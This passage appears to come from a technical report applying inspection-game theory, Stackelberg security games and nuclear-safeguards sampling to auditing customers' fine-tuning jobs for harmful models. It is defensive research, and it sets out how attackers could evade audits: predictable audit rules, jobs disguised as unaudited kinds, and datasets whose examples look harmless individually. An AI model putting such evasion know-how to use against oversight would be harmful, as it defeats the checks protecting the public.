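The audit rate also needs a margin above the threshold because, at exactly the threshold, the attacker is indifferent and may still attack. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an auditor who fixes audit probabilities for many people claiming benefits or credit, and assumes that indifferent claimants do whatever is worst for the auditor. In one example, half the claimants are entitled to a low payment and can pretend to be entitled to a high one. If the auditor checks slightly more than 25% of high claims, everyone is honest and the auditor's payoff is close to 1.875 per claimant. At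 exactly 25%, those entitled to the low payment may all lie, which would reduce the payoff to 0.25. There is therefore no exact best rate, because the auditor can always improve on a rate slightly above the threshold by moving closer to it without reaching it.

In the fine-tuning example, auditing 40% of jobs instead of 36% costs 4 cents more per job and still deters attackers if *d* is as low as 0.5. That extra cost is small compared with the roughly $8,000 the provider loses on average from an attack at the exact threshold.

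So far the game has ignored false alarms. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes them and assumes they hurt both sides. Honest customers can then be flagged too, which slightly weakens their reason to be honest. With a false positive rate of 1%, the necessary audit rate would rise only from 35.6% to 36.1%, even if a false alarm hurt an honest customer as much as a correct flag hurts an attacker.

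False alarms matter more for the provider's costs. If each flag again takes $30 of a reviewer's time, the average audit of an honest job costs $1.30 at a 1% false positive rate and $2.50 at 5%. In the study by Egler and colleagues, the looser threshold raised detection only from 56.2% to 60.1%, which would let the provider audit 33% of jobs instead of 36%. The cost per job would rise from 46 cents to 83 cents, so on these figures the provider does better with the strict threshold and a few more audits.

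### What commitment is worth

In the game as described, each side chooses without knowing the other's plan. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (Maschler, 1966) instead lets the inspector announce a random plan in advance. The other party has promised to obey the rules, so it cannot openly threaten to break them. A fine-tuning service has the same asymmetry. The provider can publish an audit rate, but a customer who has accepted the terms of use can hardly announce that one in 5,620 of its jobs will be harmful whatever the provider does.

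Once the attacker knows that the provider audits slightly more than 36% of jobs and will keep doing so, its best response is not to attack. The provider then loses only the cost of the audits, *p·c*, which is about 36 cents per job, compared with $1.78 without commitment.

The provider audits at almost the same rate whether or not it commits in advance, so committing doesn't save anything on audits. The $1.42 difference is the damage from harmful models that get through without commitment, because attackers then still attack some of the time. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, found the same pattern in games with several inspections over time. An inspector who commits uses the same random schedule as one who doesn't, but the other party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

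In general, the loss is (*c*/*d*) × *G*/(*G* + *F*) with commitment and *c*/*d* without it. A higher penalty therefore benefits the provider only if it commits. Das and colleagues prove a version of this for their auditor, who always commits, showing that higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave the auditor worse off.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the advantage of commitment extends beyond inspection games. In any two-player game of the kind it studies, a leader who commits to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in the Nash equilibria of the game without commitment. Intuitively, the leader could always announce what it would have done anyway. Most of the paper's conclusions no longer hold with three or more players, and a fine-tuning service has at least hundreds of customers.

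The extra players do little harm as long as the provider commits to a rate. If it audits each job with a probability of 36%, one customer's risk does not depend on what the others submit, and each attacker faces the two-player game. If the provider instead ran a fixed 100 audits a day on 280 jobs, it would still audit about 36% of them, but attackers could halve that rate by submitting another 280 harmless jobs. Das and colleagues also considered an auditor who adjusts its rates after seeing the mix of claims. Under their assumptions, which include that no single claimant is large enough to shift the mix, this did no better than fixing the rates in advance.

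Commitment is not worth its cost if almost nobody wants to attack. The equilibrium without commitment assumes enough would-be attackers to make one job in 5,620 harmful. If there are fewer, a provider that decides from day to day whether to audit will never do so, and every would-be attacker will attack. When a missed attack costs *L* = $10,000, the average damage per job exceeds the 36 cents that deterrence costs once would-be attackers account for more than one job in about 28,000. Between those two rates, a provider deciding from day to day would not audit, although committing to audits would leave it better off. If a missed attack cost $1 million, commitment would pay with as few as one would-be attack in 2.8 million jobs.

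The hard part is making the commitment believable. A provider with 10,000 jobs a month spends about $3,600 a month on audits, and if the audits deter attackers, they find nothing except false alarms. The provider could then save money by cutting them, with no visible harm until attackers notice. Avenhaus and Krieger describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, avoids this problem. Its member states agree on how often to inspect and fund the agency accordingly, so it does not reopen the question for each inspection. A company could do something similar by setting aside the audit budget for a year and having an outside firm confirm how many audits took place. It would also need to publish the number of audits, because customers often can't tell whether anyone has audited their job.

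### Announcing the rate but not the jobs

If a provider announces that it audits 40% of jobs at random, an attacker learns the risk of an audit but not how to avoid it, because every job is equally likely to be chosen. If the provider instead announced which 40% it would audit, the audit rate would be the same, but an attacker could submit one of the other jobs without risk, so the audits would no longer deter attacks.

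A predictable audit rule has the same effect as publishing a list of the jobs to be audited. A provider might audit every job with more than 1,000 examples, or every customer's first job. Attackers who work out the rule will send smaller datasets or begin with a harmless job. A provider can still audit some kinds of job more than others, as long as every kind has some chance of being audited. The provider also has to make the random draw after the customer has submitted the job. Otherwise an employee could leak the result, or the customer could withdraw.

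*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses a principle from computer security to defend announcing the audit policy in advance. The principle is that a mechanism should still work when everyone knows how it operates, as good encryption does so long as the key is secret. In a random audit, the secret is the draw that decides what gets inspected.

The principle applies better to the audit rate than to the audit's methods. Knowing *p* does not help an attacker build a job that the audit will miss, but knowing the auditing agent's prompts and tools might, and that would lower *d*. A provider can publish its audit rate and keep those details secret.

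### Severe penalties and frequent audits

A provider that can't afford more audits might try to raise the penalty instead. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offense if they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The authorities can alter that comparison by changing either the probability of conviction or the punishment. Catching offenders takes police and courts, whereas a larger fine costs little to impose, so the authorities may be tempted to punish severely and inspect rarely. In the example, raising *F* from $4,000 to $19,000 would cut both the necessary audit rate and the cost of auditing by three quarters.

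Becker notes, however, that people with judicial experience commonly believe that the probability has more effect than the punishment, and that no prominent theory explained why. The inspection game partly explains this. An attacker who is caught loses *G* as well as *F*, so a 10% rise in *p·d* raises the expected loss by 10%. When *F* is four times *G*, a 10% rise in *F* raises the expected loss by only 8%. When *F* is a tenth of *G*, which may be closer to the truth for many online customers, the same rise in *F* adds less than 1%.

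Punishment also has drawbacks. Blocki and colleagues study a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records and chooses both the audit probabilities and the penalty. Fear of a severe penalty makes the workplace less productive whether or not anyone breaks the rules, and in their model this loss grows in proportion to the penalty. Choosing both quantities at once is a harder mathematical problem because they are multiplied together in the attacker's payoff, but Blocki and colleagues found an efficient way to get as close to the best solution as the defender wants. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each examine only some of the cases, and to a separate penalty for each kind of case.

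The same idea fits the simple game. Suppose that every $1,000 of penalty costs the provider 10 cents per job, because harsh terms drive away some honest customers (again an invented figure). The provider then wants the smallest total of audit costs and penalty costs that still deters. With *a* as the cost per dollar of penalty, the total is

*cG*/(*d*(*G* + *F*)) + *aF*,

and it is lowest when *G* + *F* equals the square root of *cG*/(*ad*). That gives a penalty of about $3,200, an audit rate of 42% and a total cost of 74 cents per job. Because of the square root, making penalties four times cheaper would only halve the audit rate, to 21%. A provider that has to pay for its penalties in lost customers will therefore want a moderate penalty together with a substantial number of audits.

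### What an online customer can lose

Governments can impose large fines. Das and colleagues cite China's export controls, under which an unlicensed exporter pays five to ten times the illicit turnover. If the turnover is the gain, an exporter who pays five times that amount has a net loss of four times the gain, as in the example where *F* = 4*G*. They also cite Virginia, where a driver who evades a toll owes the toll and a fee of up to $100. If the toll is $5, a $100 fee is 20 times the gain.

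A fine-tuning provider has no such powers. The most direct loss for an attacker who is caught is the fee for the job, which averaged $120 in the study by Egler and colleagues and can be under a dollar for a small dataset. With *F* at $120 and an audit of every job, the provider would deter only attackers who value the harmful model at less than about $154. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail its safety checks, which is fair to honest customers but removes even this penalty.

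A banned attacker loses whatever the account was worth. That may be a great deal for a company that has built its products on a provider's models, but it is almost nothing for an attacker who can open a new account in a few minutes. Identity checks make a ban harder to recover from, because the attacker then needs another person's documents or another registered company to return. An account with a long history is also hard to replace. OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers all have such accounts, so they could not regain access after a ban by signing up again.

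A provider could also ask for a deposit and keep it if an audit and a human review both find the job harmful. This would be the most predictable penalty, since it needs no court. To deter an attacker with a *G* of $1,000, the deposit would have to be at least $780 even if the provider audited every job, and many honest customers would refuse to pay it. Asking for a smaller deposit, and only from customers who decline to verify their identity, might be easier to defend.

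Prosecution is the most severe penalty, but an attacker will multiply the punishment by the chance that it happens. As an invented example, a 1% chance of losing $100,000 adds $1,000 to *F*. The chance of prosecution is probably small if the attacker lives abroad, and breaking a company's terms of use is often not a crime in itself. Verified identity also helps here, because without it the police may have nobody to charge. If the attacker uses a stolen account, *F* is close to zero, because the account's owner suffers the ban and loses the deposit.

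### What the attacker could get elsewhere

Becker's comparison with other uses of time and resources also applies to *G*, so *G* counts only how much more the provider's service is worth to the attacker than their next best option, which is often a model with public weights.

Suppose a harmful version of a closed model is worth $1,000 to an attacker. If there were no alternative, *G* would be $1,000, and with a penalty of $1,000 the provider would have to audit 89% of jobs. Now suppose the attacker can download an open-weight model, retrain it for $50 and get a result worth $800. That option is worth $750, so *G* falls to $250. The same $1,000 penalty is now four times the gain, and auditing 36% of jobs is enough. (All these figures are invented.)

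Good open models therefore make attackers easier to deter, but deterring them prevents less harm, because they can do much of the same harm with an open model. When a closed model is well ahead of every public one, *G* and the necessary audit rate are both high. That lead changes with each release, so an audit rate that was sufficient when a model came out may be higher than necessary a year later.

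### Attackers who cannot be deterred

The calculation assumes an attacker who weighs gains against losses and knows roughly what both are, but some attackers don't fit this description. A government's intelligence service may value a capable model at far more than any penalty a company could impose. A person planning a massacre may not care about a ban or even a prison sentence. Others have never heard of the audits or don't believe in them.

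Attackers also differ in how much they want the model, and a given audit rate deters only those whose gain, *G*, is below a certain level. With a penalty of $4,000, auditing 36% of jobs deters attackers who would gain up to $1,000, and auditing every job deters those who would gain up to about $5,100. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a similar dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency. The statistician Carl Bennett said administrators were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem" because they wanted to rely on the detection probability for states with different incentives.

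Audits are still useful against attackers who ignore them, because they block a share *p·d* of those attackers' harmful jobs. When *F* is four times *G*, the audit rate that deters other attackers blocks only 20% of these jobs. Auditing every job blocks 56%, at least on the first attempt.

For this group the provider has no reason to stop at the deterrent rate. Each extra audit costs *c* and saves *d·L* if the job is harmful, whatever the audit rate is. So the provider should audit every job if undeterred attackers account for more than *c*/(*dL*) of all jobs, and otherwise audit only enough to deter the other attackers. With *L* at $10,000, the threshold is one job in 5,620. With *L* at $1 million, it is one in 562,000, and a provider would need great confidence in its customers to believe that its own share was lower. For a model that could help someone kill many people, the damage from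 a single missed job is far higher, and auditing at random would save too little money to justify leaving jobs unexamined.

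## Dividing audits among kinds of job: Stackelberg security games

The basic inspection game gives one audit rate for all jobs. But attackers gain more from some kinds of job than from others, and a provider that can't audit everything has to choose how to divide its audits among them. If it audits only the kind that attackers want most, they can switch to the next most valuable kind. Airport police have the same problem when they have more terminals than patrols, and game theorists have modeled it as a security game.

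### Targets, coverage and payoffs

A security game has one defender and one attacker. The defender has a limited number of resources, such as patrols or bomb-sniffing dogs, and assigns them at random to a set of targets. A target's coverage is the probability that the defender protects it. The attacker learns the coverage of every target, but not where the patrols will be on a particular day, and then attacks one target. The game is called a Stackelberg game because the defender commits first and the attacker responds.

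*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) sets out a compact version of these games that later work builds on. Each target has four payoffs, one for each side if the target is covered and one for each side if it isn't. In the paper's example, an attack gives the attacker 30 and the defender −20 if the target is uncovered, and −10 and 5 if it is covered. If a target is covered with probability *c*, the attacker expects 30 − 40*c* from attacking it, so attacking stops being worthwhile when coverage reaches 75%. Coverage of the other targets doesn't change these payoffs and only affects which target the attacker picks.

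For a fine-tuning provider, the resources are audits and the targets are kinds of job. The provider could sort jobs by base model, subject area, the customer's standing (new, verified or long established), or all three. Four base models, ten subjects and three levels of standing would make 120 kinds. Each kind's coverage is its audit probability, *p*. As in the basic game, the payoffs for an audited job are averages that allow for missed detections.

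Suppose a provider sorts its jobs into software, finance and chemistry and receives equal numbers of each. An attacker who wants money would gain 10 from a harmful software model, 6 from a finance model and 3 from a chemistry model. The penalty *F* is 2 and the detection rate *d* is 0.6. The provider can do 0.8 audits for every three jobs (one of each kind), so it can audit 80 jobs on a day with 300. All the numbers are invented, and the payoffs are in thousands of dollars.

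| Kind of job | Attacker, no audit | Attacker, audit | Provider, no audit | Provider, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 | 2.8 | −100 | −40 |
| Finance | 6 | 1.2 | −40 | −16 |
| Chemistry | 3 | 0 | −10 | −4 |

The provider can't deter this attacker, because even auditing every software job would leave the attacker an average gain of 2.8. The provider can still make the attack less profitable and catch it more often.

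### Computing the best split

The standard method goes back to *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to*, a 2006 paper by Conitzer and Sandholm. *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, by Conitzer and Korzhyk, describes the method as solving one linear program for each reply the attacker could make. A linear program maximizes a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and computers solve even large ones quickly. Each program here covers the case where the attacker picks a certain kind of job. It finds the audit rates that are best for the provider among those that make this pick the attacker's best one. The provider then adopts the rates with the highest payoff across all the programs.

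The example needs three programs. The software program maximizes the audit rate on software jobs while keeping software at least as attractive to the attacker as finance and chemistry, and keeping the sum of the three rates at or below 0.8. The finance program does the same for finance jobs. The chemistry program has no solution, because chemistry would be the attacker's best choice only if the provider audited at least 97% of software jobs, which would exceed the 0.8 limit. The other two programs give the same rates, about 65% for software, 15% for finance and zero for chemistry.

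Conitzer and Korzhyk show how to merge the separate programs into one. But the number of possible assignments still grows very fast, which is a problem for defenders with many resources. Kiekintveld and colleagues calculate that ten patrols can be assigned to 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways. They prove that the defender can work with only the 100 coverage probabilities, because some random schedule will always produce them if they add up to no more than the number of patrols. On random games with 20 targets and five resources, this cut the average computing time from 4.68 minutes to 0.002 seconds.

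Their paper also includes a simpler method, called ORIGAMI, that needs no linear programs. It works whenever covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, which is true of any audit that catches some harmful jobs. ORIGAMI starts with the most attractive target and adds coverage until that target is only as attractive as the next one. It then covers both, keeping them equally attractive, until they match the third, and so on. It stops when the resources run out or when a target has full coverage. If *x* is the attacker's gain from each of the covered kinds, the audit rate for kind *i* is

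*p*ᵢ = (*G*ᵢ − *x*)/(*d*(*G*ᵢ + *F*)).

In the example, auditing a software job lowers the attacker's gain from it by 7.2, the difference between the two software payoffs. Auditing 56% of software jobs lowers the expected gain from software from 10 to 6, the same as finance, and uses 0.56 of the 0.8 audits. To keep the two equal after that, the provider has to give 40% of the remaining audits to software and 60% to finance, because an audit lowers the gain from a finance job by only 4.8. When the audits run out, the expected gain from both is about 5.3. Chemistry needs no audits because its gain is only 3. On a day with 300 jobs, the provider would audit about 65 of the 100 software jobs and 15 of the 100 finance jobs.

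The next table compares this with two simpler plans. The attacker will choose the highest figure in each row.

| Audit rates (software, finance, chemistry) | Gain from software | Gain from finance | Gain from chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 15%, 0% | 5.3 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 80%, 0%, 0% | 4.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 27%, 27%, 27% | 8.1 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

Spreading the audits evenly is by far the worst of the three options, because more than half of the audits go to jobs this attacker doesn't want. Putting all of them on software is only slightly worse than the best split.

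More audits would lower the attacker's gain further, to a minimum of 2.8. At about 1.6 audits for every three jobs, software and finance would be no more attractive to the attacker than chemistry, so the provider would start auditing chemistry jobs too. At about 1.73, the provider would be auditing every software job, and additional audits would not lower the gain any further.

ORIGAMI divides audits without using the provider's own losses, even though the provider loses two and a half times as much from a harmful software model as from a harmful finance model. If the provider moves audits from finance to software, the attacker switches to finance, where there are now fewer audits, and moving them the other way sends the attacker to software. The losses matter only for deciding which of two kinds of job, equally attractive to the attacker, the provider would rather see attacked.

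### More than one type of attacker

The split leaves chemistry jobs unaudited because an attacker who wants money has better options. Another attacker might want only a chemistry model.

Suppose that one attacker in 20 is trying to make a weapon, would use only chemistry jobs, and would cause damage of 1,000. If the other 19 choose finance, the provider's average loss under the original split is about 85 per attack, of which 50 comes from the unaudited chemistry jobs. Auditing 56% of software jobs, no finance jobs and 24% of chemistry jobs lowers the average to about 81. The money-seeking attackers still slightly prefer finance, and the provider now catches about 15% of the weapon-seekers. With more than one type of attacker, the provider's losses do affect the split, and a rare but very harmful type can justify audits that would be wasted on the common type.

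Having several types of attacker also makes the computation harder, because the provider needs a linear program for every combination of their replies. Two types and three kinds of job make nine combinations, but five types and 120 kinds make about 25 billion. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. No fast method can guarantee a good approximation either unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A provider can avoid most of this computation by using fewer kinds of job. It is unlikely to know enough about its attackers to fill in 120 rows of payoffs for each of five types anyway.

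### How kinds of job differ from airport terminals

One patrol can guard a terminal however many people pass through it, but a provider needs more audits to keep the same audit rate when it receives more jobs. Das and colleagues point to this difference between their audit problem and security games, in which the resources needed for inspection don't grow with the number of attackers. ORIGAMI still works if the provider counts the audits that each step requires. Suppose there are ten finance jobs for every software job, and the provider still has 0.8 audits per software job. The best plan is then to audit 57% of software jobs and 2% of finance jobs, because raising the audit rate by the same amount takes ten times as many audits for finance jobs. The attacker's gain rises from 5.3 to 5.9.

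Attackers can also disguise one kind of job as another, which they can't do with a terminal. If a provider audits no chemistry jobs, an attacker can present a software job as chemistry. If this took no effort and always worked, the attacker would gain the full 10, which is worse for the provider than the 8.1 from auditing every kind equally. So unequal audit rates help only if the kinds are hard to fake. The base model is the safest basis for sorting, because the provider runs the training and knows which model it is using. Account history is also fairly hard to fake, but subject area is not. A provider that sorts by subject should use an inexpensive check of the dataset itself instead of relying on the customer's description.

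### When the attacker can't see the rates

The model assumes that the attacker knows every audit rate. Some attackers will know none of them, and the provider usually can't tell which attackers know the rates. In general games this is a serious problem, because the best strategy to announce can differ from the best strategy to use in secret.

Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in many security games, the defender's best commitment is also part of a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the attacker cannot observe the defender's strategy. This holds when any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. A police dog that patrols one terminal at a time meets this condition, and so does an audit of a single job. If the resources are also interchangeable, there is normally only one such strategy, which in the fine-tuning example is the 65–15–0 split. A provider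 can therefore use that split without knowing whether attackers have discovered the audit rates.

The split is the same in both games because it also minimizes the attacker's maximum gain, which is 5.3 whatever the attacker knows. Commitment still lowers the provider's losses, as in the basic game. In the equilibrium without commitment, the attacker chooses software 29% of the time and finance 71%, and the provider loses about 43 per attack. If the provider commits and the attacker chooses finance, the provider loses about 36.

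The condition can fail when a single resource has to cover several targets together. Air marshals, for example, have to fly complete tours and can't skip a leg. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and one patrol, which covers either the first two or the last two. No attacker wants to attack the last two. A defender who commits to a schedule still sends the patrol there half the time, because covering the first pair more often would drive the attacker to the target where an attack does the most damage. If the attacker can't see the schedule, patrolling the last pair achieves nothing, and the defender should always cover the first pair. A provider could run into this problem if several kinds of job used the same dataset, so that auditing one effectively audited them all.

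When an attacker strikes several targets at once, the defender's best coverage can depend on whether the attacker can see it. Suppose the defender badly wants to protect one target, but a patrol there would do little good once an attack is under way. A defender who commits publicly covers that target heavily to send the attacker elsewhere. If the attacker can't see the coverage, it doesn't deter attacks, and the patrol would do more good at other targets. In one of the paper's examples, with three targets and two attacks, a defender who commits publicly covers the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, but never covers it without that commitment.

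To see how often this matters, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack, the best commitment was almost always part of a Nash equilibrium. Even when resources came in bundles, the exceptions generally made up fewer than 6% of games. Exceptions were much more common with two or three attacks. Fine-tuning services may well face several attacks at once, since one customer can submit a software job and a finance job on the same day. If so, the provider needs a better idea of what attackers know before it relies on the split.

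### Ties between targets

ORIGAMI makes targets equally attractive to the attacker, so it nearly always ends in a tie. In the example, the attacker gains 5.3 from either software or finance, but the provider loses 61 on average from an attack on software and only 36 from one on finance. Most of the literature assumes that the attacker will choose the target the defender prefers, an outcome called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, although the attacker has no reason to do so. The usual justification is that the defender can break the tie by changing its coverage very slightly.

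In the example, moving one percentage point of coverage from finance to software is enough to make the attacker prefer finance. The attacker then gets 5.34 from finance and 5.22 from software, and the provider's loss from the attack on finance rises by only 0.24.

*On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) proves that this works under the condition that Korzhyk and colleagues use, if the target the defender wants attacked has some coverage to remove. With bundled resources it can fail, because reducing the coverage of one target also reduces that of its neighbors. In one example, the defender's predicted payoff under the standard solution is −1/3. Small changes to that solution secure no more than −2/3, although a quite different plan secures almost −1/2. In ten sets of random games where each resource had to cover at least 24 targets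 together, the standard solution overstated the payoff the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of cases. This is another reason for a provider to keep its audits separate.

In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved a broader result about such ties. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another reply that is just as good for itself but worse for the leader. If the payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range, with probability one there is a single best commitment, and it is either pure (involving no randomness) or mixed and unstable.

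The proof divides the leader's possible strategies into regions, so that the follower has the same best reply throughout each region. Within a region, the leader's payoff is linear, so the best point is at a corner. A corner that is not a pure strategy lies on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between two replies. The leader would get the same payoff from both only by coincidence. Zero-sum games are an exception, because replies that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader.

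The theorem is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's result that in almost all games the leader can get as close as it likes to the best payoff even if ties go against it. Bulinski and colleagues accept this, but worry that a commitment very close to the tie depends on the attacker noticing tiny differences in payoff. An attacker who is slightly careless, or who values the targets slightly differently from what the defender thinks, may choose the other reply. They also show that when the leader's payoffs are drawn from a wide range, it is unlikely that the best commitment is mixed and the loss from the other reply is small.

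The theorem does not formally cover security games, because it assumes that a separate payoff is drawn for every combination of strategies, and in a security game many combinations have the same payoff. But the tie between software and finance has the weakness the theorem describes, with a difference of 24 at stake. The theorem is also not a reason to stop choosing audits at random, since attackers can avoid predictable ones.

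As a remedy, Bulinski and colleagues recommend planning for an attacker who may choose any reply that is close to the best, including the one that hurts the leader most. In the example, the provider could audit 74% of software jobs and 6% of finance jobs. Finance would then be better for the attacker by 1.0, and the provider's loss would be 38.5 instead of 36.5. Accepting an extra loss of 2 to avoid a possible loss of 61 seems worthwhile unless the provider is very sure of its estimates.

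### Misjudged gains

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using security games to oversee AI at three stages. The first is training, where attackers supply a developer with corrupted examples or ratings, and the defender commits to a random plan for rechecking some of them. The second is evaluation, where a limited number of reviewers have to cover areas such as coding, medicine and law. The third is choosing which model should handle which task. The paper does not cover customers' fine-tuning jobs, but the first two stages pose similar problems. It reports no experiments.

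Its list of obstacles is useful to a fine-tuning provider. For training data, the first obstacle is estimating the payoffs, which means working out how much harm a given piece of bad data would cause. The data is noisy and changes over time, and its suppliers may collude. Attackers also see only part of the audit plan, and the model assumes a stronger attacker than most real ones. For evaluation, Kim and colleagues add that averages can hide rare disasters, and that human and AI reviewers make different mistakes.

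Estimating payoffs is probably the hardest of these for a fine-tuning provider too. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that in a game with commitment, the defender needs to know the attacker's payoffs, but the attacker doesn't need to know the defender's. No provider has a list of what harmful models are worth to attackers. The next table shows how much the attacker gains from the most attractive kind of job when the provider plans for gains of 10, 6 and 3 but the true gains are different.

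| True gains (software, finance, chemistry) | Planned split (65–15–0) | Even split | Best split for the true gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 6, 3 (as planned) | 5.3 | 8.1 | 5.3 |
| 20, 12, 6 | 11.4 | 16.5 | 11.0 |
| 7, 6, 3 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 13, 6, 3 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 5.9 |
| 10, 8, 3 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 10, 6, 9 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 6.7 |

If every gain is twice as high as the provider thought, the planned split is still nearly the best one. Knowing how the kinds of job compare therefore matters more than knowing what each is worth in dollars. Moderate mistakes about software or finance make the planned split less effective, but it still does better than an even split.

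The planned split does worse than an even one only in the last row, where the provider has badly underestimated the gain from a kind of job it doesn't audit. Leaving chemistry out is correct as long as its true gain is below about 5.3. Above that, attackers move to chemistry and face no audits. The provider may not find out, because it learns about harmful jobs mainly by auditing.

One precaution is to set a minimum audit rate for every kind of job. If the provider audits 20% of chemistry jobs and divides the rest as ORIGAMI recommends, it audits 57% of software jobs and 3% of finance jobs. This raises the attacker's gain from 5.3 to 5.9 if the estimates are right, but lowers it from 9.0 to 7.7 if chemistry is really worth 9. Whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on how much the provider trusts its estimate for chemistry, and few providers would have much reason to trust it.

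The detection rate can also be wrong. If *d* is really 0.45, the attacker gains 6.5 under the planned split, while a split designed for the true rate would limit the gain to 5.9.

### Attackers who cannot switch

Arms control inspectorates face a similar problem when they divide inspections among countries. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) looks for a rational basis for the division, mainly for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and concentrates on the conditions for deterring violations. It uses games with many players, since each state decides for itself whether to break the rules. A security game instead has one attacker who compares all the targets and picks the best. That attacker can respond to heavy inspection of one target by choosing another, but a state can't avoid its own inspections this way.

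Some fine-tuning attackers are in the same position. A person who wants a chemistry model for a weapon has no use for a finance model, and a new customer can't quickly become an established one. If no attacker can switch, auditing software jobs does not push anyone toward finance, and the provider has no reason to make the kinds equally attractive to attackers. It should deter attackers on as many of the important kinds as it can.

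The two approaches can lead to very different splits. Suppose the penalty in the example is 20 instead of 2, and each kind of job has its own attacker. Deterring all three attackers would require auditing about 56% of software jobs, 38% of finance jobs and 22% of chemistry jobs. That is 1.16 audits for every three jobs, but the provider has only 0.8. It could use 0.77 to deter the software and chemistry attackers, leaving finance almost unprotected. ORIGAMI would audit 45% of software jobs, 27% of finance jobs and 8% of chemistry jobs. Each attacker would still expect to gain about 1.9, so none would be deterred.

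## How many training examples to read: sampling rules from arms control

After choosing a job to audit, a provider has to decide how much of the dataset to read. Reading 10,000 training examples at one minute each would take a person about 167 hours. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem at sites that store thousands of fuel items, and they have a standard rule for how many to measure.

### The chance of finding at least one

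Suppose a dataset has *N* examples, of which *r* are bad, and an inspector reads *n* of them at random. The inspector finds nothing only if all *n* come from the *N* − *r* good examples. The chance of this, written *β*, is the number of samples that contain only good examples divided by the number of all possible samples:

*β* = C(*N* − *r*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The chance of finding at least one bad example is 1 − *β*.

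This formula is awkward to solve for *n*, but there is a shortcut. The first bad example stays out of the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does, the second stays out with probability 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1), which is very slightly lower, and so on for all *r*. Ignoring these small differences gives *β* ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)^*r*, and therefore

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*r*)).

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses this formula in its inspections and rounds the result up. The formula is an approximation that slightly overstates the chance of a miss, so it gives slightly larger samples than necessary. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, show that the excess is at most three items in every case that matters for nuclear inspections.

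The next table gives the approximate number of readings for a dataset of 10,000 examples.

| Bad examples | 50% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 30 | 46 |
| 100 | 69 | 295 | 450 |
| 10 | 670 | 2,589 | 3,690 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 |

The number of examples the provider must read depends much more on how many it assumes are bad than on the target detection rate. If 100 examples are bad, raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% requires reading about 50% more examples. If only 10 are bad, a 95% detection rate requires reading almost nine times as many as it would with 100 bad examples.

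If 1% of a large dataset is bad, reading about 300 random examples gives the provider a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, whether the dataset has 10,000 examples or 10 million. But if the number of bad examples stays at 100 while the dataset grows to 10 million, the provider has to read about 295,000. Small datasets require reading a larger share of the examples. With 5 bad examples among 500, which is also 1%, the provider has to read about 225, or nearly half.

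All these figures assume a random sample. An inspector who always reads the first 300 lines of a file checks only the lines that an attacker has most reason to keep clean.

### Readers who miss things and readers who see too much

The formula also assumes that a reader recognizes every bad example and never objects to a good one. *Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) uses the term "attributes sampling" for inspections where the difference between true and false is this plain. Reading training data is closer to the paper's contrasting case, variables sampling, in which measurements have errors and an inspector will sometimes accuse an honest party.

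If a reader recognizes a bad example with probability *w*, the required number of readings is the earlier figure divided by *w*. A reader who recognizes half of the bad examples needs twice as many readings, about 590 if 100 are bad and about 5,177 if 10 are. If very few are bad, even reading all 10,000 examples may not be enough. With four bad examples, this reader has a 94% chance of noticing at least one. If each example looks harmless on its own, as in the jobs that Davies and colleagues describe, *w* is zero and no sample size helps.

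Dividing by *w* works only if the misses are independent. A reader who doesn't know chemistry may miss every bad example in a chemistry dataset, and more readings by the same person won't change that. A second reader who knows the subject would help more.

If a reader wrongly objects to 1% of good examples and the provider flags a job after a single objection, an honest dataset has about a 95% chance of being flagged in 295 readings. That is the same as the detection rate for a dataset with 100 bad examples, so the provider learns almost nothing from the sample. To keep false alarms at 1% of honest jobs, the reader could object to no more than about one good example in 29,000.

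The provider could instead count the objections and flag a job only if there are too many. If 1% of good examples draw wrong objections, a dataset with 100 bad examples among 10,000 would draw objections to about 2% of its examples, compared with 1% for an honest dataset. Telling the two apart with about a 5% chance of error in each direction takes roughly 1,600 readings, more than five times as many as before. The provider would also need to know the normal objection rate for that kind of customer, which will be much higher for a company that moderates abusive comments than for one that summarizes medical papers.

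A remedy that takes less work is to have a second person check each example the first reader objects to. This corrects careless mistakes, but it doesn't help when the example is ambiguous.

### Three instruments for three sizes of defect

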